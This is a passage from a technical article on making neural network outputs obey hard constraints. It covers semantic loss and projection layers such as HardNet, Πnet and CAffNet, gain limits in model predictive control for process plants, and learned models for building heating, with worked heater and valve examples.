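The loss can then be 1 minus the truth of the rule. With the first formula, only the smaller number affects the loss, so training lowers the green probability but not the red one. With the last formula, the loss is zero whenever the two numbers add up to at most 1, so outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 fully satisfy the rule.

A rule's truth value can also change when the rule is reworded without changing its meaning. Suppose exactly one of the two lights must be on. With the product $ab$ for "and" and its usual counterpart, $a + b - ab$, for "or", the rule has truth $0.88 \times 0.58 = 0.51$ when written as "red or green, and not both", but 0.41 when written as "red without green, or green without red".

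Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a loss that depends only on the meaning of the rule. It treats each output as an independent coin toss with the predicted probability, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the result obeys the rule:

$$L = -\ln \sum_{\text{permitted states}} \;\; \prod_{i \text{ on}} p_i \prod_{i \text{ off}} (1 - p_i)$$

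The traffic light rule permits three states. Both lights are off with probability $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, only red is on with probability $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, and only green is on with probability $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The rule holds with probability 0.58, so the loss is $-\ln 0.58 = 0.545$. The product version of fuzzy logic happens to give the same 0.58 for this rule. For "exactly one light", the semantic loss uses $0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46$, however the engineer writes the rule.

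Xu and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, this is the only function that meets their requirements. Two of these are that a stricter rule never has a lower loss and that a definite answer obeying the rule has a loss of zero.

The sum can take a lot of computation, because 30 outputs that are each on or off have over a billion states. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) treats the calculation as weighted model counting, the general problem of adding up the probabilities of all states that satisfy a formula. Automated reasoning can often use the rule's structure to avoid listing every state. This matters for large rule sets such as the one in ROAD-R, a collection of driving videos with logical rules about what can appear together.

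Xu and colleagues tested the loss on image recognition with few labels, using the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one class. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a simpler penalty on unconfident predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from making the network's predictions on the unlabelled pictures more confident. With all the labels available, the rule made almost no difference. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the experiment did not test the rule under a distribution shift.

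Semantic loss is a soft constraint, so the trained network can still predict that both lights are on. The rule also doesn't specify which light is on. When the network gives red a probability of 0.7 and green 0.6, the loss pushes the green probability down slightly harder than the red one, with slopes of 1.21 and 1.03. If the light is actually green, this favors the wrong answer, and only a label can correct it.

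A final step can guarantee compliance by picking the most probable permitted state, which here is "only red", with probability 0.28. The answer then obeys the rule for every picture, including those where the light is green.

### Moving an output to the nearest permitted point

Numerical limits allow a similar final step. Suppose a network sets the power of two heaters on one circuit, and the fuse allows 4 kW in total. For some input the network's raw output is 3 kW and 2 kW, which is 1 kW too much. A projection layer replaces the raw output $\hat y$ with the nearest point in the permitted set $C$:

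$$P(\hat y) = \text{the point } z \text{ in } C \text{ that minimises } \|z - \hat y\|$$

For one linear limit, $a \cdot y \le b$, there is a formula:

$$P(\hat y) = \hat y - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\, \max(0,\; a \cdot \hat y - b)$$

Here $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = 4$. The excess is $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, so the layer subtracts 0.5 from each heater's value and returns (2.5, 1.5). It leaves an output such as (1, 2) unchanged, because the excess is negative.

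Which point is nearest depends on how the engineer measures distance. If a change to the second heater counts three times as much as the same change to the first, the nearest point is (2.25, 1.75). When the outputs are different quantities, such as a temperature and a flow, the choice of units can also change which point is nearest.

As with the anchor method for extrapolation, projection cannot increase the overall distance from the right answer $t$ if $t$ is permitted and the permitted set is convex, so that averages of permitted points are also permitted:

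$$\|P(\hat y) - t\| \le \|\hat y - t\|$$

The correction can still make one output worse. If the right answer was (3, 1), projecting the raw output (3, 2) reduces the total squared error from 1 to 0.5. But the first heater's value, which was correct, becomes half a kilowatt too low.

### Training through the layer

The engineer can avoid some of this damage by including the layer in training. While the fuse limit is active, the layer computes

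$$y_1 = 2 + \frac{\hat y_1 - \hat y_2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = 2 - \frac{\hat y_1 - \hat y_2}{2}.$$

Raising $\hat y_1$ by a small amount raises $y_1$ by half as much and lowers $y_2$ by half as much. Training multiplies these slopes by those of the earlier layers, as it does for any other layer. If the right answer is (3, 1) and the final output is (2.5, 1.5), training raises $\hat y_1$ and lowers $\hat y_2$. When the raw output reaches (3.5, 1.5), the final output is (3, 1). The raw output still exceeds the limit by 1 kW, but this does no harm because the layer always removes the excess.

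If the engineer adds the layer only after training, the network doesn't learn to allow for the layer's corrections. Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles. When they added it after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal, but when the layer was present during training, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision. This was a single demonstration, so it shows that adding the layer late can fail badly but not how often that happens.

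Training through the layer can leave some wrong answers uncorrected. Suppose a single heater has a limit of 7 kW, the raw output is 9 kW and the right answer is 5 kW. The layer returns 7 kW, and would return the same for a raw output of 8.9 or 9.1 kW. The layer's slope is therefore zero at this point, so the example contributes nothing to training. The engineer can train without the layer first, so that fewer raw outputs are far outside the limits when the layer is added.

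Many permitted sets have no simple projection formula, and the layer has to approach the answer in repeated steps. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, compute the gradient by working back through every step. That is simple but needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to store all the intermediate results. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, avoid the storage. Once the steps have converged to a point $s$, another step $\Phi$ leaves it where it is, so $s = \Phi(s, \hat y)$. Differentiating both sides gives

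$$\frac{ds}{d\hat y} = \left(I - \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial s}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \hat y},$$

which depends only on the final point. In practice the computer stops after a limited number of steps and uses the last one, so the gradient is approximate.

A layer can also correct a forecast's uncertainty. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) projects the mean and spread of a forecast together and trains the network through that projection. Suppose two quantities must add up to 4, and the raw forecasts have independent errors with a variance of 1 each. After projection, each variance is 0.5, and if one forecast is too high, the other is too low by the same amount.

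### HardNet, Πnet, HardNet++ and CAffNet

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) extends the one-limit formula to several linear limits, which may change with the input. Its layer measures how far the raw output exceeds each limit and removes that excess, while leaving unchanged every limited quantity that was already acceptable. Suppose the first heater also has a maximum of 3 kW. The raw output (3, 2) is within that maximum but exceeds the fuse limit by 1 kW. HardNet keeps the first heater at 3 and returns (3, 1), although (2.5, 1.5) also meets both limits and is closer to the raw output.

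The formula requires the limited quantities to be independent, so there can be no more of them than there are outputs. Ordinary equipment can break this condition. If the second heater also has a maximum of 2 kW, there are three limited quantities (the two powers and their sum) but only two outputs. The formula then gives about (2.67, 1.67), a total of 4.33 kW, which exceeds the fuse's limit.

CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes this restriction. It computes a candidate output on the boundary of each limit and each combination of limits, discards candidates that break any limit, and chooses the one closest to the raw output. In the heater example, the remaining candidates are (2.5, 1.5), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the layer returns the first. A second trained network can also move a candidate along its boundary, for example to (2.8, 1.2), if that suits the task better.

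The drawback is the number of combinations of limits, which is 616,665 for 20 limits on 10 outputs. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that single limits and the largest combinations are enough, which leaves 184,776 in this example.

Πnet handles convex sets, including some with curved boundaries such as discs, and approximates the nearest point in the set. For the heaters, it would add a third number, $s$, for the total power. This splits the problem into two sets, the points where $s = y_1 + y_2$ and the box where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $s$ each stay within their own limits. Each set has a simple projection, and the Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between them to approach the nearest point in both sets. If the algorithm stops early, equations such as a mass balance still hold exactly, but the output may exceed the other limits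 slightly. More steps make this excess as small as desired.

HardNet++ also accepts curved limits that are not convex. Goertzen and colleagues replace each limit with a straight-line approximation at the current point, take a cautious step towards satisfying it, and repeat:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top \left(J J^\top + \varepsilon I\right)^{-1} r(y_k)$$

Here $r$ lists the violations, $J$ holds the slopes of the limited quantities, and $\varepsilon$ shortens the steps. The heat from a wire grows with the square of the current $y$, so a limit on heat might be $y^2 \le 4$. If the raw output is 3 and $\varepsilon = 24$, the first three steps give 2.5, 2.27 and 2.15. Later steps get closer to 2 but never reach it, so an engineer who cannot accept any excess has to set the limit slightly lower.

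The shortened steps also help keep the method from getting stuck outside the permitted set when boundaries are curved. Without $\varepsilon$, it moves only parallel to the boundaries of limits that the output already satisfies, as HardNet does.

| | Limits handled | Satisfaction | Theorem | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, independent, no more limited quantities than outputs | Exact | Universal approximation | One formula |
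| Πnet | Convex | Equations exact, the rest to any closeness | Convergence to the nearest point | Repeated steps |
| HardNet++ | Linear and curved | To any chosen tolerance | Convergence, under conditions on the curves | Repeated steps, each solving linear equations |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits | Exact | Universal approximation | One formula per combination of limits |

Universal approximation here means that, on a bounded region of inputs, the constrained network can come as close as desired to any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. For projection onto a convex set, this follows from the inequality above. If the raw output is within 0.01 of a correct answer that satisfies the constraints, the projected output is too. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them or that the network will be accurate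 on inputs unlike the training data.

Zhao and colleagues timed some of these methods on 1,000 test problems. Each problem had five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, which is more constraints than HardNet's conditions allow. HardNet took about 2 milliseconds for the whole set but broke nearly every equation, by 0.008 on average. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds, its reduced version 0.7 seconds, and a conventional optimisation program 26 seconds, and none of the three violated any constraints. HardNet's speed is a strong reason to use it when its conditions hold, but they often don't hold for a controller with many overlapping limits.

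The correction can also make outputs change abruptly. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, point out that controllers built with HardNet or Πnet satisfy their limits but may not be smooth, which can make digital controllers chatter. CAffNet's output can jump when two candidates are equally close to the raw output, for example when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side.

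Blending is an alternative to projection. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* combines an accurate network with a second one that always gives a permitted answer, and mixes their outputs just enough to satisfy linear limits. If the second network's answer were 1 kW for each heater, mixing one third of it with two thirds of the first network's (3, 2) would give (2.33, 1.67), which uses exactly 4 kW.

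### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees require that at least one output satisfies every rule. If the engineer adds a rule that the heaters must supply at least 5 kW on cold nights, no output on those nights can satisfy both that rule and the 4 kW fuse limit. The layer then has no permitted output to project onto, and what it returns depends on the software. Such conflicts are most likely in extreme conditions, when demands rise and equipment reaches its limits, so they may never occur in the training data. The engineer has to show that the rules are compatible for every input the system could meet, or specify which rule to relax when they conflict.

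The limits must also come from correct measurements. Suppose other appliances share the circuit, and the layer computes the heaters' limit as the fuse's capacity minus the measured load. If the meter reads 1 kW too low, the layer allows 4 kW when only 3 kW is available. The output (2.5, 1.5) satisfies the computed limit but still blows the fuse. If the meter's error is never more than 1 kW, subtracting 1 kW from the computed limit restores the guarantee but reduces the heating available.

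Approximate methods need further conditions. The theorem of Goertzen and colleagues requires, roughly, that the violation has no flat spots outside the permitted set where the steps could stall. Curved rules from a real problem may not meet this condition.

*PL-KKT-hPINN* (Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher, 2026) enforces nonlinear equations without iteration. It divides the input range into regions, replaces each equation with a linear approximation in each region, and projects the network's output onto that approximation with a single formula. In a simulated stirred-tank reactor, this cut violations by several orders of magnitude compared with an ordinary network, with nearly the same prediction error. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network when training data were scarce. The remaining violations were about as large as the error of the linear approximation, and performance collapsed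 with only two regions.

This design has a weakness in extrapolation. Its formula multiplies each region's answer by 1 if the input lies in that region and by 0 otherwise, then adds the results. For an input outside every region, the formula as written returns zero for all outputs. The engineer could add regions, but Mohammadi and colleagues centre each region's approximation on a training example, and there are none in the areas the new regions would need to cover.

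### When exact compliance raises the error

Iftakher and colleagues built a projection layer called KKT-Hardnet for curved equations and inequalities. It solves the equations that must hold at a nearest permitted point, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. For the two heaters, with the fuse limit active, these are

$$y_1 - 3 + \lambda = 0, \qquad y_2 - 2 + \lambda = 0, \qquad y_1 + y_2 = 4,$$

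which give $\lambda = 0.5$ and the familiar (2.5, 1.5). For curved rules, the layer solves such equations in repeated steps, and the solution is permitted but may not be the nearest permitted point.

They tested it on a simulated distillation column that separates a refrigerant mixture using a liquid salt. The network predicted nine quantities, including flows and compositions, from two feed rates and the reflux ratio, which sets how much condensed product returns to the column. They imposed six balances and other physical relations in one test, and only the four that are linear in the outputs in another. The table gives results on validation data.

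| | Mean squared error | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Six rules** | | |
| Ordinary network | 0.00000004 | 0.24 |
| Penalty in the loss | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| KKT-Hardnet | 0.11 | 0.00000002 |
| **Four linear rules** | | |
| Ordinary network | 0.00019 | 0.0069 |
| Penalty in the loss | 0.00065 | 0.011 |
| KKT-Hardnet | 0.00015 | 0.00000009 |

In the test with six rules, enforcing them exactly raised the error more than a millionfold, but in the test with four, the constrained network was 23% more accurate than the ordinary one. The ordinary network's error differs greatly between the tests, so errors can be meaningfully compared only within a test.

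The difference probably lies in the data. The simulated data satisfied the four linear rules to about one part in a billion, so the rules permitted the right answers and projection could only remove error. In the other test, the ordinary network reproduced the data almost exactly and still violated the rules by 0.24 on average, which suggests that the data violated them too. Iftakher and colleagues say the error is larger because the ordinary network fits the data whether or not they satisfy the physics, whereas KKT-Hardnet can fit them only as closely as the physics allows.

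The second test leaves out two rules, the balances for the two refrigerants, so the conflict probably involves those. It could come from the simulator, the constants in the equations or the units. As with a mistaken gain bound, checking each rule against the data before training would reveal the conflict. Without that check, the projection layer will make the network's outputs satisfy the rule even if the rule is wrong.

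A smaller example from the same paper makes the cost easy to calculate. The right answer is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 1 and 2, but the layer enforces $y \le x$, which is false throughout that range except at $x = 1$. The best permitted prediction is $y = x$, and its mean squared error is

$$\int_1^2 (x^2 - x)^2\, dx \approx 1.03.$$

KKT-Hardnet's error was 0.99 on the validation data and 1.06 on the training data, so it did about as well as it could while obeying the rule. The ordinary network's error was 0.03.

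Exact compliance also raised the error in a blending problem with limits on sulphur, from 68 for the ordinary network to 92 for KKT-Hardnet. The ordinary network's average violation was 551, and KKT-Hardnet's was 0.00001. If a product above the sulphur limit can't be sold, an engineer may prefer KKT-Hardnet despite its larger error.

### Permitted and still wrong

Under the assumptions above, the final output obeys the rules for every input, to within the method's tolerance, but the raw output has no such guarantee. Suppose an unfamiliar input makes the network output 30 kW for the first room and 20 kW for the second. With the fuse limit of 4 kW and the rule that no heater's power can be negative, the nearest permitted point is (4, 0). This stays within the fuse limit but leaves the second room without heat. If that room contains the water pipes, the right answer might have been (1, 3), which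 the rules also permit.

The final output of (4, 0) looks ordinary and doesn't show how far wrong the network was, so the engineer can record the size of each correction as well as its result. A correction of half a kilowatt may be routine, but one of more than 30 kilowatts is a good reason to switch to a simple thermostat.

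## Process control and building heating

A forecast with the wrong gain may do little harm if people only read it, but it can do a lot of harm when a controller uses it to set valves and heaters, because the gain determines which way the controller adjusts them and by how much.

Model predictive control works in a loop. The controller measures the present state, uses a model to forecast what various plans would do over the next minutes or hours, and picks the plan with the lowest cost. It carries out only the first step of that plan, then measures again and repeats. For a heated room, a typical cost is

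$$J = \sum_k (T_k - T_{\text{target}})^2 + r \sum_k u_k^2,$$

where $T_k$ is the forecast temperature at step $k$, $u_k$ is the heater's power and $r$ sets the price of using it.

Measuring again at every step corrects some errors. If the forecast is always 1 degree too high, the controller can compare it with the thermometer and subtract the difference. A wrong gain is harder to correct this way, because the error depends on what the controller does.

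### What a wrong gain does to a valve

Suppose a product is 2 degrees too cold, and opening a steam valve by one percentage point warms it by 0.5 degrees. A simple controller tries to remove the whole error in one step, so it moves the valve by the error divided by the model's gain. The error that remains is

$$\text{next error} = \text{error} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{true gain}}{\text{model's gain}}\right).$$

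| Model's gain (degrees per point) | Valve movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | Opens by 4 points | On target |
| 1 | Opens by 2 points | 1 degree too cold |
| −0.5 | Closes by 4 points | 4 degrees too cold |
| 0.01 | Would open by 200 points | Valve hits its limit |

In the third row, the model has a gain inversion, so the controller closes the valve to warm the product. The product gets colder, and the controller closes the valve further. The error doubles at every step until the valve is shut.

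In the last row, the sign is right but the gain is close to zero, so the controller calls for a larger movement than any valve can make. If the valve was half open, it opens fully and leaves the product 23 degrees too hot. The controller then shuts it completely, which leaves the product 27 degrees too cold.

By the formula, the error shrinks only if the model's gain has the right sign and is more than half the true gain. Overestimating the gain slows the controller but doesn't stop the error from shrinking. A sign rule is therefore enough for this controller only if it comes with a well-chosen minimum gain.

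A price on valve movement prevents the wild swings but causes a different failure. The best movement $m$ for an error $e$ and a model gain $\hat g$ then minimises $(e - \hat g m)^2 + r m^2$, which gives

$$m = \frac{\hat g\, e}{\hat g^2 + r}.$$

With $r = 0.05$, the correct gain of 0.5 opens the valve by 3.3 points. With a gain of 0.01, the predicted benefit is too small to justify opening it by more than 0.4 points, so the product stays cold.

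### Hartman's penalties and the objection to them

In the 1990s, process-control companies began to put neural networks into such controllers. To address wrong gains, Eric Hartman's *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (2000) added a penalty to the training loss wherever a gain left its permitted range. Hartman also used extrapolation training, which applies the penalty at inputs outside the training data.

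Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003), objected that this approach checks only a tiny sample of the possible inputs and guarantees nothing about the rest. They gave ten reasons why neural networks should never control a manufacturing plant, including gain inversions, which make the controller close valves it should open, and regions of zero gain, which make its response infinite. They compared the networks to a control valve that no plant would buy because it was built to stick at random and sometimes run backwards.

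They also argued that a predictive controller cannot avoid extrapolating. Even if the log covers both the present operating point and the next one, the path between them may cross a region with hardly any data. *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-linear Approximator* (Turner, Guiver and colleagues, 2004), a patent from the same company, adds that operators can keep a model away from the extremes of its inputs, but the model still has to interpolate between operating points. An ordinary network may fit the data at both ends of that path, but its gain in between could take any value.

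Turner and Guiver worked for AspenTech, which sold a competing controller, and their "never" was too strong. They were right about sampled penalties, but a verifier can now supply the missing guarantee for some networks. Their complaint about zero gain still applies to networks whose neurons level off. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* (2023) reports the same failure in a learned controller. Its remedy is to extend each neuron's output in a straight line once the input passes a set boundary.

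In *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC*, a paper from the software company Pavilion Technologies, Martin conceded that the failure to extrapolate is the best-known drawback of neural networks. As a remedy, Martin proposed using a network to modify a model built from physical equations.

### Building the network from its gain

Turner and Guiver's alternative, the Bounded Derivative Network, starts with the gain and works back to the output. With one input $p$, the gain is an ordinary network built from tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

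$$\frac{dy}{dp} = a + \sum_j v_j \tanh(w_j p + b_j)$$

Each term in the sum lies between $-|v_j|$ and $|v_j|$, so the gain has limits that anyone can read off the weights:

$$a - \sum_j |v_j| \;\le\; \frac{dy}{dp} \;\le\; a + \sum_j |v_j|$$

The training procedure keeps these two limits within the range that the engineer allows. To get the output, we integrate. The slope of $\ln\cosh z$ is $\sinh z / \cosh z$, which is $\tanh z$, so

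$$y = c + a p + \sum_j \frac{v_j}{w_j} \ln\cosh(w_j p + b_j).$$

The integrated-slope networks of 2019 use the same idea, but they need a computer to approximate the integral. Here it has an exact formula.

Far from the data, where $|z|$ is large, $\cosh z$ is almost exactly $e^{|z|}/2$, so $\ln\cosh z$ is almost exactly $|z| - \ln 2$. Every term becomes a straight line, and so does the output. An ordinary tanh network levels off there, and its gain falls to zero.

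One neuron is enough for the heater that warmed a room by 4, 7, 9 and 10 degrees at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kW:

$$y = 3.16 + 2p - 1.36 \ln\cosh(p - 2.5)$$

This curve passes through all four measurements, apart from rounding. Its gain is $2 - 1.36\tanh(p - 2.5)$, which always lies between 0.64 and 3.36 degrees per kilowatt. Beyond the data, the curve soon becomes nearly a straight line with a slope of 0.64 degrees per kilowatt, and it reaches 12.0 degrees at 7 kW.

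Turner and Guiver call the network a universal approximator, but Turner and colleagues state in their patent that it is not one. The limits on the gain may explain the difference. The network can approximate any continuous function without these limits, but they restrict $\sum_j |v_j|$ to at most half the width of the permitted range. Each tanh term can change the gain by at most $2|v_j|$ in total, so all the rises and falls of the gain together cannot exceed the width of the range. If the permitted range is 0.5 to 3, for example, a gain that falls from 3 to 0.5 cannot rise again. This suits a heater or a reactor with steadily diminishing returns, but not a process whose gain rises and falls repeatedly.

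The guarantee is also weaker when there are several valves. Suppose two connected rooms each have a heater, and the model predicts that each heater warms its own room by 1 degree per kilowatt and the other room by 0.95. To warm the first room by 1 degree and leave the second unchanged, the controller would raise the first room's heater by 10.3 kW and lower the second's by 9.7 kW. If the true effect on the other room is only 0.3, it should raise the first by 1.1 kW and lower the second by 0.33 kW.

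Turner and Guiver describe this problem and point out that checking each gain against fixed limits does not detect it. They say their own network guarantees an invertible model, meaning one that a controller can use to work out which moves produce a desired result. But limits on individual gains cannot guarantee invertibility when there are several inputs. For example, a range of 0.5 to 1.5 allows all four gains to equal 1, in which case no combination of moves can warm one room without warming the other.

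The two sides later arrived at similar mathematics. Hartman, Piche and Gerules (2009), in *Method and Apparatus for Training a System Model with Gain Constraints*, patented training with an optimiser that handles the gain limits as constraints. A related patent, *Method and apparatus for training a system model*, combines a linear part with the integral of a sigmoid. For the usual sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, that integral is $\ln(1 + e^z)$, and

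$$\ln\cosh z = \ln(1 + e^{2z}) - z - \ln 2.$$

Apart from scaling and a straight line, the two curves are the same.

### The evidence from polymer plants

Plastics plants were the main market for these controllers. A plant makes several grades of plastic in the same reactor, and the material it makes while switching grades may meet neither specification. The process is strongly nonlinear, so a controller with one fixed gain may handle these switches badly.

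Turner and Guiver fitted their network to data from a polypropylene plant. The network used the amount of hydrogen added to predict how easily the molten plastic flows. It explained 93% of the variation, and its gain declined smoothly as hydrogen increased. They report that the network was in use in more than 30 polymer production control applications worldwide. SABIC, the operator of a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, credited the controller there with faster grade changes, higher throughput and less off-specification material.

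These are the vendor's claims and a customer's testimonial, and Turner and Guiver give no before-and-after figures for the plant. Jan Versteeg, the SABIC manager they quote, also co-wrote *Advanced control methods improve polymers' business cycle* (Karagoz, Mercer and colleagues) with AspenTech staff. SABIC had good reason to know whether its plant ran better, but even if it did, we could not tell how much of the improvement came from the gain limits, because a new nonlinear controller may well outperform an older one whatever network it uses.

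There is little evidence from elsewhere. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* describes a plant that already had a validated model of its chemistry. The AspenTech controller could not use that model directly, so the engineers ran the model about 50,000 times to cover the operating region and trained a Bounded Derivative Network on the results. This confirms that industry used the network. But with so many simulated cases, the network had to extrapolate less than one trained on a plant's log.

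In *Monotonic Recurrent Bounded Derivative Neural Network*, Minin and Lang (2009) tested the design at Siemens against a version that carries information from one time step to the next, using data on shellfish, share prices, brain signals and ball bearings. The two versions had similar errors on most of these datasets. Minin and Lang did not include an unconstrained network in their table or use either version for control.

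### Three years in a three-room apartment

The evidence from buildings is better because researchers have published their data, errors and failures. The most detailed comparison of models is in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, which covers an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, with a living room between two bedrooms. Water running through ceiling panels heats or cools each room.

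The researchers recorded temperatures, power, sunshine and outdoor conditions from May 2019 to May 2022. They averaged the records over 15-minute steps, discarded the 23% with missing values, and cut the rest into more than 11,000 overlapping series of up to three days. They trained on 80% of these series and compared the models on more than 750 full three-day series from the other 20%. Each model forecast 288 steps ahead from known weather and heating.

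Their constrained design adds two parts together. A neural network $f$ handles the effects that are hard to write down, and a short physical formula handles heating and heat loss. For one room, the next temperature is

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + f(x_k) + a\,u_k - b\,(T_k - T_k^{\text{out}}) - \sum_y c_y\,(T_k - T_k^{y}),$$

where $u_k$ is the heating power, $T^{\text{out}}$ is the outdoor temperature and $T^y$ is the temperature of a neighbouring room. Cooling counts as negative power and has its own coefficient. Training finds $a$, $b$ and $c_y$ together with the weights of $f$.

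The network $f$ receives only sunshine and the time, so changing the heating cannot change its output. Heating now therefore raises the next temperature by $a$ per unit of power. At each later step, a fraction $1 - b - \sum c_y$ of that warmth remains. If the neighbouring rooms stay at fixed temperatures, the gain after $i$ steps is

$$a\left(1 - b - \sum_y c_y\right)^{i-1},$$

which is positive if $a$ is positive and the fraction is too. When the neighbours warm up as well, they return some of the heat, which only adds to the gain. The researchers prove this for any number of connected rooms.

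They write each coefficient as an exponential, which keeps it positive. The proof also requires $b + \sum c_y$ to be below 1, which the exponential form does not guarantee. This condition held in their experiments, and they suggest capping the coefficients where it might not.

They tested three versions. The first has a separate model for each room, the second has separate networks but a physical formula shared across rooms, and the third shares both. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on all the inputs. They trained a second LSTM with a penalty on negative gains. The table shows the mean absolute error in degrees Celsius, both for the best training run and averaged over three to five runs with different random seeds.

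| Model | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, separate model per room | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Constrained, everything shared | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Constrained, shared formula and separate networks | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| LSTM | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| LSTM with penalty | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Linear physical model | 1.79 | not reported |

The constraint did not reduce accuracy here and may have improved it a little. The test series came from the same three years in the same apartment as the training data, so this did not test the networks under a distribution shift. The researchers also used the test series to decide which weights to keep during training, so the networks' errors look somewhat smaller than they would on fresh data.

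The models differed much more when the researchers changed the heating. They took one bedroom's real heating pattern from March 2021, left the other two rooms unheated, and used each model to forecast temperatures with that heating, with the same amount of cooling, and with neither. The constrained model they plotted, which shared both parts, forecast a warmer bedroom under heating, with the warmth spreading to the living room and then to the far bedroom. Both LSTMs gave almost identical forecasts in all three cases, and at some points they forecast a colder bedroom with heating than with cooling.

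The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 100 so that violations would dominate the loss. They then computed more than two million gains for each LSTM. The penalty made the gains smaller but did not change the share with the wrong sign.

A penalty on negative gains can easily shrink the gains without correcting their signs. If training divides every gain by ten, the penalty falls by 90% and every sign stays the same. Shrinking the gains may also reduce accuracy very little, if the network can forecast the temperature without using the heating at all. A larger weight, or a penalty on gains below a positive minimum, might have worked better. The researchers tried neither, and they applied the penalty only to the last forecast of each series to save computing time.

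### How past controllers conceal the effect of heating

A network can forecast a heated room without learning what heating does because of the way thermostats behave. Suppose $W$ is the temperature that a room would reach without heating, given the weather, and each kilowatt adds 1 degree. A controller aims for 20 °C and supplies $u = 0.8\,(20 - W)$ kilowatts. The room then reaches

$$T = W + 0.8\,(20 - W) = 16 + 0.2\,W.$$

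On a day when $W$ is 15, the heater supplies 4 kW and the room reaches 19 °C. When $W$ is 12, it supplies 6.4 kW and the room reaches 18.4 °C. A model that forecasts $16 + 0.2W$ is right every time, and its gain from heating is zero. So is the model

$$\hat T = 16 + 0.2\,W + h\,\bigl(u - 0.8\,(20 - W)\bigr)$$

for any number $h$, because the bracket is zero in every record. The gain of this model is $h$, which could be 1, 0 or −5. As long as the same controller stays in charge, more records of this kind cannot settle which is right, and neither can a test on held-back records.

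The Swiss apartment came close to this. Several controllers had run it over the three years, but they all tried to keep it comfortable and reacted to the weather in similar ways. The apartment's east side is entirely glass, so the sun strongly affects its temperature. The researchers suspect that the LSTMs had learned how the apartment and its controllers behave together, instead of how the apartment itself responds to heat.

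This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a better controller. A new controller will choose different heating for the same weather, so the bracket will no longer be zero and the forecast will depend on $h$. Replacing the controller is a distribution shift, even if the weather and the building stay the same.

Less flexible models are also at risk. In the same study, a linear regression on recent measurements gave heating in one room a negative coefficient. The engineer can reduce the problem by varying the heating at random for a while, so that it no longer depends on the weather. Occupants may object, and a plant may not be able to vary its inputs this way and still meet its specification. A sign constraint needs no such experiment, but it fixes only the sign of the effect, so the size still has to be estimated from the data.

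### Learned models in charge of rooms

Jiang and Dong (2024), in *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, compared a constrained neural network with an unconstrained LSTM inside a working control loop. They used EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, to simulate a family house in Denver in summer. The constrained network has separate parts for the weather, the occupants and the air conditioning, with positive weights on the path from the air conditioning to the temperature.

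The LSTM's forecasts were more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.36 °C against 0.75 °C. But when Jiang and Dong put each model into a predictive controller for one example day, the LSTM did worse. They measured discomfort in degree-hours (one degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour).

| Controller | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | 14 |
| Predictive, with LSTM | 89 |
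| Predictive, with constrained network | 0.57 |

The LSTM had a gain inversion, meaning that it predicted lower temperatures when the air conditioning did less. The controller using it would have turned on the heating to cool the house, but heating was unavailable in the cooling season, so it left the air conditioning off all day. The constrained controller cooled the house in advance and cut the peak load by up to 78%.

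This shows that a more accurate model can be far worse for control, but not how often this happens. Jiang and Dong report results for one simulated house on one day. Another version of their constrained network had an error of 0.6 °C, lower than the first version's, and no sign violations, but its forecast barely changed between no cooling and full cooling. They recommend checking the size of the response as well as its sign.

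*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Wang and Dong, 2025) reports a harder test in a real student office in Syracuse, New York. A constrained model of the office served as a practice environment, where a second network, the agent, learned to run the ventilation by trial and error. The agent then began controlling the real equipment in early 2025.

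Compared with a standard set of control rules, the agent reduced the heating and cooling load by about 31%, largely by bringing in cool outdoor air. Average daily discomfort fell from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours. The sign constraint held throughout, but the system made two mistakes unrelated to signs.

The first arose because the students had moved out and heat lamps had replaced them. The model was trained on data from when people occupied the room, so it overestimated the heat from the lamps and its forecasts were too warm. On one February day, the system kept cooling a room that had not reached its upper temperature limit.

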